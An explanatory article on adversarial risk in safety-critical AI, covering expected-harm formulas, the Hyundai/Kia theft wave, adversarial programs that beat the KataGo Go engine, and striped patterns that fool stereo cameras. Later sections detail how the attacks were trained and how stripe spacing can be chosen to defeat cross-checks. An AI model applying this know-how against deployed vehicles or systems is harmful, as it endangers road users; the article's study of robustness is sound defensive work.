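# How an attacker's knowledge of a model's flaws changes the risk of failure in safety-critical AI

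## Why a rare failure stops being rare once someone can cause it

Engineers usually judge a machine's safety by how often it fails in service, such as per kilometre for a car or per patient for a medical device. An AI system that steers a car or reads a scan learns its behaviour from examples rather than following written rules. It can have a low failure rate and still fail every time on certain inputs, if those inputs are rare. Judging its safety by that rate assumes that nobody is looking for them. Someone who finds such an input can deliberately produce it, repeatedly, where it does the most harm, and the old failure rate is then a poor guide to how many accidents there will be.

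A *flaw* is a property of a system that makes it fail on some inputs, whether or not anyone knows of it. A *trigger* is an input or situation that causes such a failure. A flaw is also a *vulnerability* if someone could deliberately use it to cause harm. An *attacker* is a person or program that chooses inputs to make the system fail. *Ordinary conditions* are those in which nobody is trying to make the system fail, and the *ordinary failure rate* is how often it fails under them, per kilometre, game or patient.

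A flaw can become dangerous without any change to the system. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, calls vulnerabilities in AI models static because they are already present and need only be discovered and exploited. The paper places them under AI security, which deals with attacks, and reserves AI safety for unintended harm, though it acknowledges that the distinction is often blurred. For example, a safety engineer asking how often a trigger occurs and a security engineer asking who can produce it may be studying the same flaw.

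### An everyday example

A wave of car thefts in the United States shows the pattern outside AI. Millions of Hyundais and Kias lacked an immobiliser, the device that keeps an engine from starting unless it recognises the electronic code in the key. Owners who start their cars with the key never notice that it is missing. Then a "challenge" spread on TikTok, with videos that showed viewers how to hot-wire the cars using a USB cord and a screwdriver (Fortune, 2023). The missing immobiliser is the flaw, starting the car without its key is the trigger, and an attacker could learn how to do it from a few minutes of video.

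NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put the number of cars at about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias, and its *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft* linked the challenge to at least 14 reported crashes and eight deaths. For 2021, an insurers' research body found 2.18 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle insured for one year) among Hyundais and Kias without immobilisers, against 1.21 for the rest of the industry, according to Fortune. By the second half of 2023, the Hyundai and Kia figure was 11.7, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. The two counts may not cover the same models, so the ratio between them is rough. The cars had not become any easier to steal in those two years, and as far as anyone can tell, the difference was that more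 people knew how to steal them.

To fix the flaw, the carmakers offered free software that lets the engine start only with the key in the ignition and lengthens the alarm from 30 seconds to a minute. Thefts stopped climbing steeply but did not fall, with the rate going from 11.5 claims in the first half of 2023 to 11.7 in the second. Vandalism claims ran at five times the rate for other brands. IIHS presumes that failed thefts explain this, since a thief who gives up has usually already broken a window or damaged the steering column. If so, thieves who knew about the flaw probably kept damaging some cars that no longer had it.

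### What an attacker can see

How much an attacker can learn about an AI model depends on their access to it. With *white-box access*, the attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. With *grey-box access*, the attacker can run the model on inputs of their choice but cannot read the weights. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only observe the deployed system, for example by watching a self-driving car pass on the street.

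Usage varies in the literature. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they know. It calls someone who can query a model but knows nothing else about it a black-box attacker, whereas the definitions above give that person grey-box access. NIST's grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, for instance of a model's architecture but not its weights. So a "black-box attack" in a published paper may well have needed many thousands of queries that no member of the public could have sent to a car.

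NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers study them anyway to learn how a system performs in the worst case and whether a proposed defence works. Testing a defence requires an *adaptive attack*, a new attack designed with knowledge of that defence, because stopping only older attacks is weak evidence that the defence works.

The levels also overlap, because someone who can only watch the target may own a *surrogate model*, a different model that does the same job, and may prepare the attack on that model, whose weights they can see in full. If the attack then also works on the target, it *transfers*. Much of the practical value of hiding a model depends on how often attacks transfer, which varies a great deal from case to case.

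### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works. *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, lists six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which is that it should not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), by the mathematician Claude Shannon, likewise assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim are the same rule, that a design should stay safe when the enemy knows it. The opposite practice is *security through obscurity*, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it fails.

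Kerckhoffs's and Shannon's reasons also apply to machines that a company sells or sends out on the road. Kerckhoffs observed that if too many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, any engagement involving one of them could compromise it, even if none of them is a traitor. Shannon addressed the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied that assuming they do know is pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out.

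A cipher depends on one secret, its key, which Kerckhoffs wanted the correspondents to be able to change at will. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws from this the general rule that any secret is a place where a security system may break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. A flaw in a trained model is much harder to replace than a key, because the developer didn't choose it and can't change it by picking a new number. To remove it, the developer has to retrain the model or build something around it, test the result and update every copy. An operator who counts on nobody finding the flaw is therefore relying on a secret that takes months to change, and may not know what the flaw is.

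### Two expected harms

When every car in a fleet runs the same driving model, two short formulas give the number of crashes to expect from a single flaw in that model.

Ordinary crashes per year = D × ρ × c

Crashes from attack per year = K × a × n × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| D | kilometres that the fleet drives in a year | 200 million |
| ρ (rho) | triggers per kilometre under ordinary conditions | 1 per billion km |
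| c | chance that a trigger causes a crash | 0.1 |
| K | probability that a willing attacker knows the flaw | 1 |
| a | attacks per year, given such an attacker | 1 |
| n | vehicles that meet the trigger in each attack | about 21 |

These values are illustrative. Under ordinary conditions, the fleet encounters the trigger 200 million × one billionth = 0.2 times a year, and one encounter in ten ends in a crash. That makes 0.02 crashes a year, or one every fifty years, a rate few safety engineers would worry about.

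Suppose an attacker places the trigger beside a road for one hour. If 500 of these cars pass the spot every day, about 21 pass in an average hour (500 ÷ 24). With the same c of 0.1, the attack causes about two crashes, as many as a century of ordinary use would. The first crash would probably close the road, which could prevent a second. But if each passing car has a one-in-ten chance of crashing, the chance that at least one of the 21 crashes is nearly 90 per cent, and ordinary driving would take about fifty years to produce one crash.

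The formula for attacks does not contain ρ. If the flaw were a hundred times rarer, ordinary use would cause one crash in 5,000 years, but an attacker's hour by the roadside would still cause two. Rarity can protect the fleet from an attacker only if it makes the flaw harder to find, which lowers K.

How far it lowers K depends on how people search. An attacker who can only watch cars and wait for one to misbehave is limited by ρ, like everybody else, and at one trigger per billion kilometres would wait a very long time. An attacker who can run the model at home can try thousands of altered images in an afternoon and keep those that push the model towards a mistake. If they have the weights, they can also calculate which alteration to try next. For this attacker, an input that never occurs in nature is no harder to reach than one that occurs daily. Most attackers don't need to search at all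 if someone else has published the flaw. The TikTok viewers, for example, had not discovered anything themselves. Even when the first person to find a flaw says nothing, K tends to rise over time because somebody else may find the same flaw independently, which is called *rediscovery*.

It is worth asking how small K must be before accidents become the larger danger again. Setting the two formulas equal gives K = Dρ ÷ (a × n), since c cancels, and with the invented values that comes to 0.2 ÷ 21, or about one per cent. The operator would have to be 99 per cent sure that no willing attacker knows the flaw. With the flaw a hundred times rarer, the threshold drops to about one in ten thousand. This is a slightly odd result, but it follows: the rarer a flaw is in ordinary use, the more certain the operator has to be of its secrecy if accident is to remain the main worry. (Both risks may of course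 be small. The claim concerns which of them dominates.)

To apply Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer sets K to 1 and checks whether the result is tolerable. If it isn't, another term on the right-hand side has to be reduced. Repair reduces c, which appears in both formulas, so it makes the fleet safer from both accidents and attacks. One common kind of repair is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. An operator can also reduce n, for instance by halting the fleet after the first unexplained crash. Secrecy reduces only K, so it does not change the risk of ordinary accidents.

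### What the formulas leave out

An average crash rate doesn't show whether crashes are spread out or clustered. Under ordinary conditions, failures across a fleet are close to independent. One car meets the trigger in March in one city, another meets it some years later somewhere else, and there is time to investigate in between. Under attack, failures are linked because the cars run copies of one model, with the same weights and hence the same flaw. Whatever fools one car can fool the next, so an attacker needs to learn of the flaw only once to use it against all of them. Kerckhoffs described a similar problem with ciphers. Once the enemy has solved one dispatch, he can immediately read every later one in the same key.

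In the invented fleet, suppose K is just under one per cent, so that attack and accident each account for 0.02 expected crashes a year. The chance of two or more accidental crashes in the same year is about 1 in 5,000. The chance of two or more crashes from an attack, all within the same hour, is about 1 in 160, some thirty times higher even though the expected number of crashes is the same. This calculation treats the outcomes for the 21 cars as independent, which may understate the risk, because the cars carry the same model past the same object in the same light. A c of 0.1 might mean that each car has a one-in-ten chance of crashing, but it might also mean that one placement of the object in ten makes nearly every passing car crash, and a patient attacker will test placements beforehand until they find one that does.

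Computer chips provide the most extreme example. Suppose a popular 64-bit processor multiplies one particular pair of whole numbers wrongly, perhaps only in the last binary digit. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, so a machine doing a billion random multiplications every second would need about 10²² years to hit the bad one. For practical purposes, ρ is zero. But in a 2007 note on a microprocessor bug attack, the cryptographer Adi Shamir argued that an intelligence organisation that knew the pair could use a single chosen message to break any key in any program based on RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, on any of the millions of PCs with that processor. *Bug Attacks* (Biham, Carmeli and Shamir, 2008) presents the case for RSA and several other schemes. It describes such bugs as a minor nuisance in most applications, citing the Intel division bug, which gave slightly inaccurate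 results for extremely rare inputs. They become dangerous when an attacker can choose the numbers being multiplied.

Attackers also choose where and when a trigger appears, so c and n differ from their values in ordinary use. A trigger that arises by chance may appear on an empty road where cars move at walking pace, but an attacker will prefer a fast bend or a junction where cars have little time to recover. That raises both c and the severity of each crash, although the formulas count only the number of crashes. An attacker will also prefer the busiest hour. If a tenth of the day's 500 cars came through between eight and nine in the morning, n would be 50 instead of 21, and the expected number of crashes in that hour would be five. The calculation above assumes an average hour and an unchanged c, so it underestimates the crashes a competent attacker would cause.

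Developers of driving systems often cite the distance their cars have covered without a serious failure. This is good evidence about ordinary risk, though expensive to collect. The chance of meeting no trigger in T kilometres is e^(−ρT), which falls to 5 per cent when ρT is about 3. To be 95 per cent confident that the trigger turns up less than once in a billion kilometres, a developer must therefore drive about three billion kilometres without meeting it. The invented fleet would take fifteen years to do this, and the result would be a bound on ρ, the one quantity that plays no direct part in an attack. K depends on who is searching and what access they have, a on their motives, and n on where they choose to stand. Test mileage under ordinary conditions provides almost no information about any of these. It could help estimate c if the cars met the trigger often enough, but they won't when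 the trigger is this rare.

Designers of modern cryptography can often prove their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparably strong proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice, and a newly discovered attack may defeat such defences.

### When knowledge changes little

Some failures stay rare even after the flaw is known, because nobody can reproduce the trigger. A camera might misjudge a bend only when low sun, a wet surface and the shadow of one particular bridge coincide. An attacker who knows this can't arrange the sun, so a stays at or near zero and the ordinary failure rate is still the right measure of the risk. This no longer holds if the attacker can imitate the trigger more easily, for example with a bright roadside lamp that affects the camera in the same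 way as the sun.

In other cases the trigger is easy to produce and nobody has anything to gain from it. The clearest example is a flaw that hurts only the person who triggers it, and describing it in the manual probably wouldn't raise the risk much. But people can gain in ways that are easy to overlook. In 2015, a risk analyst might have listed money and transport as motives for car theft, but would hardly have thought of a dare on a video app.

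The most dependable case is one where a backup catches the error. If the invented cars had a separate radar that braked for obstacles regardless of the driving model's output, and it prevented nine crashes in ten, c would drop from 0.1 to 0.01. Ordinary use would then produce one crash in 500 years, and the hour by the roadside would produce an expected 0.2 crashes instead of two. The attacker could know everything about the flaw in the driving model and still mostly fail. This holds only as long as the backup does not share the flaw, and ordinary conditions are a poor guide to whether it does. If two sensors have never failed together in a billion kilometres, we know that chance seldom defeats both at once, but an attacker who knows about the radar will look for an object that does.

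## KataGo: a superhuman Go program with a flaw that ordinary play did not expose

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. When neither side can gain anything more, both pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

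Computers now play Go far better than people. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and the gap has widened since, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Many enthusiasts and professionals practise against it and use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe a program that plays Go badly but beats KataGo in nearly every game. As far as they knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before, despite years of public use.

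Every opponent is trying to beat the program, so "ordinary conditions" here means, slightly more loosely, games in which the opponent tries to win by playing good Go, without looking for moves that only this program answers badly.

### How KataGo learns and chooses its moves

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to look ahead, following a likely move, then a likely reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network estimates the chance of winning there, and the search uses that estimate to update its ratings of the moves that led to that position. Go programmers call each such pass a *visit*, and more visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the network they attacked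 plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

The network learned from *self-play*, games that KataGo played against itself. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of each game's result closer to the actual result. Because a search looks further ahead than the network alone, imitating it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. The network under attack, the strongest at the time, had learned from about 57 million such games. Wang and colleagues estimated that its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, or more than 43 years of work for a single V100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

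In self-play, each side punishes the other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that this tends to find the easy exploits and train them away, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops well short of that ideal. Both players have the same habits, so the network gets almost no practice judging types of position that neither tends to create. Large ring-shaped groups are probably one of these types, since they seem to arise very rarely in self-play.

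### What the cyclic attack does on the board

The attacking program gets KataGo to build such a ring and then captures it. In a typical game annotated on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacking program makes poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent. On move 20 the attacking program begins to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, so KataGo can capture it at any time. Elsewhere the attacking program stays close to the edges and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo.

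KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacking program then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which would give the ring new liberties, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often a single move before the capture.

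To locate the error inside the network, researchers compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. A few channels diverged sharply in layer 26, while the first 25 layers showed no comparable difference. Later training on cyclic positions changed those same channels. These findings show roughly where in the network the error arises, but they don't explain it.

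### How an attacking program found the flaw

Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack by training a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Although KataGo's weights are public, the researchers gave the attacking program only grey-box access, which is what a buyer of a commercial Go program would have.

The attacking program used KataGo's learning method with a much smaller network and random starting weights. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have taught it to play good Go. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a program that loses every game learns very little. Whenever the attacking program was winning often enough, training moved on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more deeply.

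This method first produced the *pass attack*. The attacking program secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passes as though those stones no longer mattered, the attacking program passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so the attacking program wins with its corner. Training the attack took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's own training, and the attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. A modest amount of search defeated it. The researchers also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the pass attack lost all 1,000 games played under this rule.

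They then ran the same training against the patched program, which produced the cyclic attack. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10 per cent. An attacker could have stopped sooner, because after 1,206 GPU-days, or twelve days on a hundred chips, the attacking program was already winning 94 per cent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

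The finished attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which no human could expect to beat it by playing well. At 10 million visits per move, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games, a sample small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. Few users would run KataGo at that setting, because each move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

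The attacking program is otherwise a terrible player. Tony Wang, one of its makers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*. The program chose its moves as if Wang would reply like KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of him would have helped, because the attack transfers poorly between different versions of KataGo. Its results against KataGo therefore come from knowledge of one opponent's mistake, and a tester who judged the program by its general strength would have dismissed it as harmless.

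### How the knowledge spread

To test whether the attack transfers, Wang and colleagues ran the attacking program, unchanged, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Even these few wins are notable, since the best human players almost never beat either program, but an operator might reasonably have found the figures reassuring.

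They were misleading about the flaw. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the recorded games until he understood the idea, then played without computer help. On KGS, an online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He also captured the ring in the fifteenth game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games in a separate series at 4,096 visits.

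The attacking program had learned a routine for steering KataGo into the trap that depended on KataGo's replies. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo reply differently, so the routine usually failed before the ring was complete. Pelrine could adapt to their replies, and once he had formed a ring, these programs misjudged it too. A low transfer rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a second system lacks the flaw.

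Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which is nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would win practically every game against any opponent. By comparison, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, he received a two-stone handicap, as The Korea Times reports. The handicap was worth roughly 18 points, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and he won the deciding game by 11.5 points, seven fewer than his starting advantage of about 18.5. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. The press accounts describe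 ordinary strong play, with solid territory and a fight in the centre.

The world's best player needed a two-stone handicap to win by ordinary means, while Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew the flaw, could win even after giving the bot nine stones. The comparison is rough because Pelrine faced a bot from 2023 or earlier, and KataGo has trained a great deal since, partly against this attack.

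Other people soon repeated the trick against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The Chinese company Tencent has not released FineArt's code or weights, but that did not protect FineArt from a method people had learned on an open model.

In a thread on the Online Go Server forum, *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, ordinary players worked out the attack from the published games. One posted a few pictures and explained that KataGo would not defend a circular group, so a player could surround it from inside and outside and then capture it. Asked whether it was really that easy, the player conceded that getting KataGo to form the circle was a separate problem. A second player tried the attack and captured a large group, but lost the game because they had neglected the rest of the board. Later someone posted a win against a bot limited to 50 playouts per move (roughly the same as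 visits), below the level at which Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman.

Finding the flaw had taken 2,223 GPU-days, but by then a player could learn about it by reading a forum thread. Using it still took some skill, because a player has to lead KataGo into the ring and keep the score close enough for the capture to matter. An attacker would need less skill to use a trigger that can be printed and stuck to a wall.

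### Repairs that stop one attack at a time

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022, after the researchers released an early version of their paper. He used a mild form of adversarial training, in which 0.08 per cent of self-play games start from positions where a cyclic attack is already under way. From these games KataGo learns how such positions end. The share is small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. By May 2023 the original attack won none of 50 games against the repaired network, even at only 32 visits.

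Wang and colleagues responded with an adaptive attack, training the attacking program for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions. It won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Wu continued the training, and Tseng and colleagues tested networks that had received more than twice as much of it. The original attack won 0 per cent of games against these networks, but a retrained one won 92 per cent.

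The table gives the results for several versions of KataGo. The compute column compares the total compute used to train the attack with the compute used to train its target.

| KataGo version | Attack | Attack's compute | Win rate, by KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
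| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 | cyclic with a larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | retrained cyclic | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | "atari" cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |

In the *gift attack*, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that should have died survives. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. Deeper search helps a great deal here. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine could copy the attack only against KataGo without search,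 and that several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The team told Wu about the gift attack and the retrained cyclic attack, and in February 2024 he added positions from both to the training data. By May the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 to 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days training an earlier version of the attacking program against the May network, and it learned to win with a bigger ring. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising.

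One contributor to the forum thread wondered early on whether Go networks would be easier to fix than image classifiers, which often learn to resist one pattern of noise but remain just as open to a slightly different one. Go seemed more hopeful because each attack until then had relied on a clear concept, and a network might learn such concepts one by one until nothing obvious was left. Later results are discouraging, at least with the amounts of training tried so far, because KataGo seems to learn each variety of ring more or less separately. A ring can be large or small, tightly or loosely connected, and the group inside it can take many shapes. An amateur sees the same idea in all of these and responds by capturing the inside group.

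Tseng and colleagues tried to cover more varieties of attack by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo with 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacking program and the rest in self-play, then retrained the attacking program against the improved KataGo. With a moderate search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had met, but the final attack still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacking program, which had never played any of the intermediate versions, learned the "atari" attack in the table using about a twentieth of the defended program's compute. ("Atari" is the Go term for a group with one liberty left, and this attack leaves many of its own stones in that state.) The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the unrepaired 2022 network beat the final version in 66 per cent of games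 at 4,096 visits.

Wu had suggested that the type of network might be at fault. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, and it may have learned a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attack, which had never played against it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 per cent at 65,536. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently, and they think self-play itself is more likely to be responsible.

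The repairs defeat the original 2022 attack, so an attacker can no longer simply download it and win. At 4,096 visits, the retrained attacks win less often than the original did, and the "atari" attack almost never wins. Copying the attacks by hand also became harder, at least for a while. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he reproduced one of the retrained cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He then needed only three attempts to reproduce the variant with the larger ring against the same network at 4,096 visits, so the difficulty depended heavily on which variant he copied.

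A repair also protects only the copies that receive it. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on another Go forum, a player named RobertJasiek asked which program had lost. Someone replied that it was probably KataGo, that Wu was already training it against the exploit, and that the copies running on KGS had presumably not been updated yet.

Tseng and colleagues still think that a Go program could become fully robust. Defending against any single known attack takes little compute, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against the whole class. The main obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defences over the nine rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program update itself while it is under attack. KataGo did not update during the attacks in any of these experiments,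 so it could lose in the same way repeatedly, whereas a human would probably change something after losing that way twice.

The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger, stronger networks that Wu began to release that month. There appears to be no published test of these attacks on KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the current version still has the flaw. The results up to 2024 give little reason to assume that it is gone. The usual case for publishing a flaw once the developer has had time to act is weaker when the flaw survives attempts to repair it.

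### What Go cannot show

The 14 per cent figure does not show how much effort an attack on a car would take. In Go, both sides see the board without error, whereas an attack on a car's camera has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The program that attacked KataGo could also practise a million times without risk, which nobody can do on a public road.

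Every game of Go also has an opponent who wants to win. In the formulas for the invented fleet, the number of attacks per year, *a*, depended on whether anyone who knew about the flaw also wanted to cause harm. Go doesn't have that uncertainty, because players try to win anyway and losing a game injures nobody. KataGo had many willing opponents from 2019 on, but nobody exploited its flaw until somebody searched for it systematically.

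It is less clear whether Go makes failure look too likely or too unlikely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable setting for building a robust system, because the program is far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the first attack to defend against was well understood. On that view, driving should be harder to defend. But the rules of Go require KataGo to answer every move using only its own evaluation, whereas a car can be designed to carry a second sensor, slow down when the readings disagree, or stop.

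## Striped patterns that make stereo cameras misjudge distance

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. Many robots, drones and self-driving cars use one to estimate the distance to obstacles because it costs less than lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Regular stripes can make a stereo camera misjudge distance by several metres. Fences and ventilation grilles cause this error by accident, so engineers have treated it as a nuisance for years. In September 2026, researchers from the University of Florida and two universities in Japan showed how someone could cause it deliberately.

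### How two cameras measure distance

The two cameras see an object from slightly different positions, so it appears in a slightly different place in each image. This shift, measured in pixels, is the *disparity*. It is large for near objects and shrinks towards zero for distant ones.

The distance follows from similar triangles. Suppose a point lies Z metres ahead of the left camera and X metres to its right. In the left image it appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. The right camera sits B metres further to the right, so in its image the point appears f × (X − B) / Z pixels from the centre. Subtracting one from the other gives the disparity, d = f × B / Z, and therefore:

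Z = f × B / d

Suppose a stereo camera has f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m, a gap between the lenses that *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in self-driving systems. An object 15 m away has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.3 ÷ 15 = 20 pixels. If the software measured 19 pixels instead, it would put the object at 15.8 m, an error that would rarely matter.

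### Why stripes cause much larger errors

To measure the disparity, the software has to work out which points in the two images show the same spot in the scene. A basic method takes a small patch of the left image, compares it with patches along the same row of the right image, and keeps the shift that gives the best match. This works well on a number plate or a face, where no two patches look alike.

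Suppose the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. A patch of stripes matches the other image at the correct shift of 20 pixels, but it matches equally well one stripe off, at 10 or 30 pixels. The formula converts a shift of 10 pixels to a distance of 30 m, and a shift of 30 pixels to 10 m. Software that lined up the first stripe in each image would find the correct shift, but a small patch from the middle doesn't include the ends of the pattern.

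At 15 m, 10 pixels correspond to 15 cm on the object. If the striped surface is flat and faces the cameras, a match that is one stripe off gives a false distance of Z × B ÷ (B ± w), where Z is the true distance, B is the gap between the cameras and w is the width after which the stripes repeat. This doesn't depend on the focal length. With a 30 cm gap and stripes that repeat every 15 cm, the object seems either twice as far away as it is or two-thirds as far, at any distance where the cameras can make out the stripes. An attacker can therefore choose the size of the error knowing only the gap between the cameras, which is often visible from outside.

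When several matches fit equally well, tiny differences between the images decide which one the software picks. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) traces the flaw to the way cameras divide a scene into pixels and to their calibration, which corrects for the lenses and the alignment of the two cameras. Pixels alone can favour a wrong match. In a hypothetical case, the true disparity is 20.5 pixels and the stripes repeat every 10.5 pixels. Software that tries only whole-pixel shifts can test 20 or 21, and both leave the edges of the stripes half a pixel out of line. A shift of 31 pixels lines them up exactly, so the wrong match scores better than the right one.

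### What engineers already knew

*Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series*, an undated white paper for Intel's customers by Zhao, Nie and colleagues, explains that fences and wire grids make it ambiguous which points in the two images match, and that a machine may then react to "ghost objects" closer than the real one. On a forum of the camera maker Luxonis, in a thread titled *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, a robot builder reported that the grilles of a fridge and a door both looked much closer than they were. At the 2022 Hot Chips chip-industry conference, a company selling stereo vision for vehicles listed the repeating pattern of roadside railings among the things its system could capture.

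One remedy is to discard doubtful measurements. Intel's cameras do this when the best match and the second best have scores that are too close. When the engineers raised the required difference in one test scene, a region of false distances became blank. A user on the Luxonis forum made a comparable setting much stricter and said it helped "immensely". That user needed only a rough two-dimensional scan, so gaps were acceptable. They may not be acceptable in a car, because a blank in the middle of the lane could be a lorry.

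A camera can also project its own irregular pattern of infrared light, which gives each patch of the image distinctive detail to match. Sunlight can wash this pattern out, so Intel sold a version of its stereo camera with infrared filters, partly to reduce the errors that repetitive patterns cause in mobile robots. The method probably helps little in a car that has to see tens of metres ahead in daylight.

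The white paper also suggests comparing the distances measured by several cameras with different viewpoints, because the true distances match while the false ones usually differ. The table applies this to the invented object at 15 m, adding a second pair of cameras only 0.2 m apart.

| Match | Distance from the 0.3 m pair | Distance from the 0.2 m pair |
|---|---|---|
| one stripe too few | 30 m | 60 m |
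| correct | 15 m | 15 m |
| one stripe too many | 10 m | 8.6 m |

Only the correct distance appears in both columns, so the software can discard the others. This works against a fence, whose spacing is unrelated to the gaps between the cameras. An attacker who knows both gaps can pick stripes that repeat every 5 cm. A match three stripes off in the first pair and a match two stripes off in the second then both give 10 m. The software might still choose the correct distance, 15 m, but agreement between the pairs no longer rules out 10 m. An engineer could make this attack much harder by choosing gaps that share no convenient divisor.

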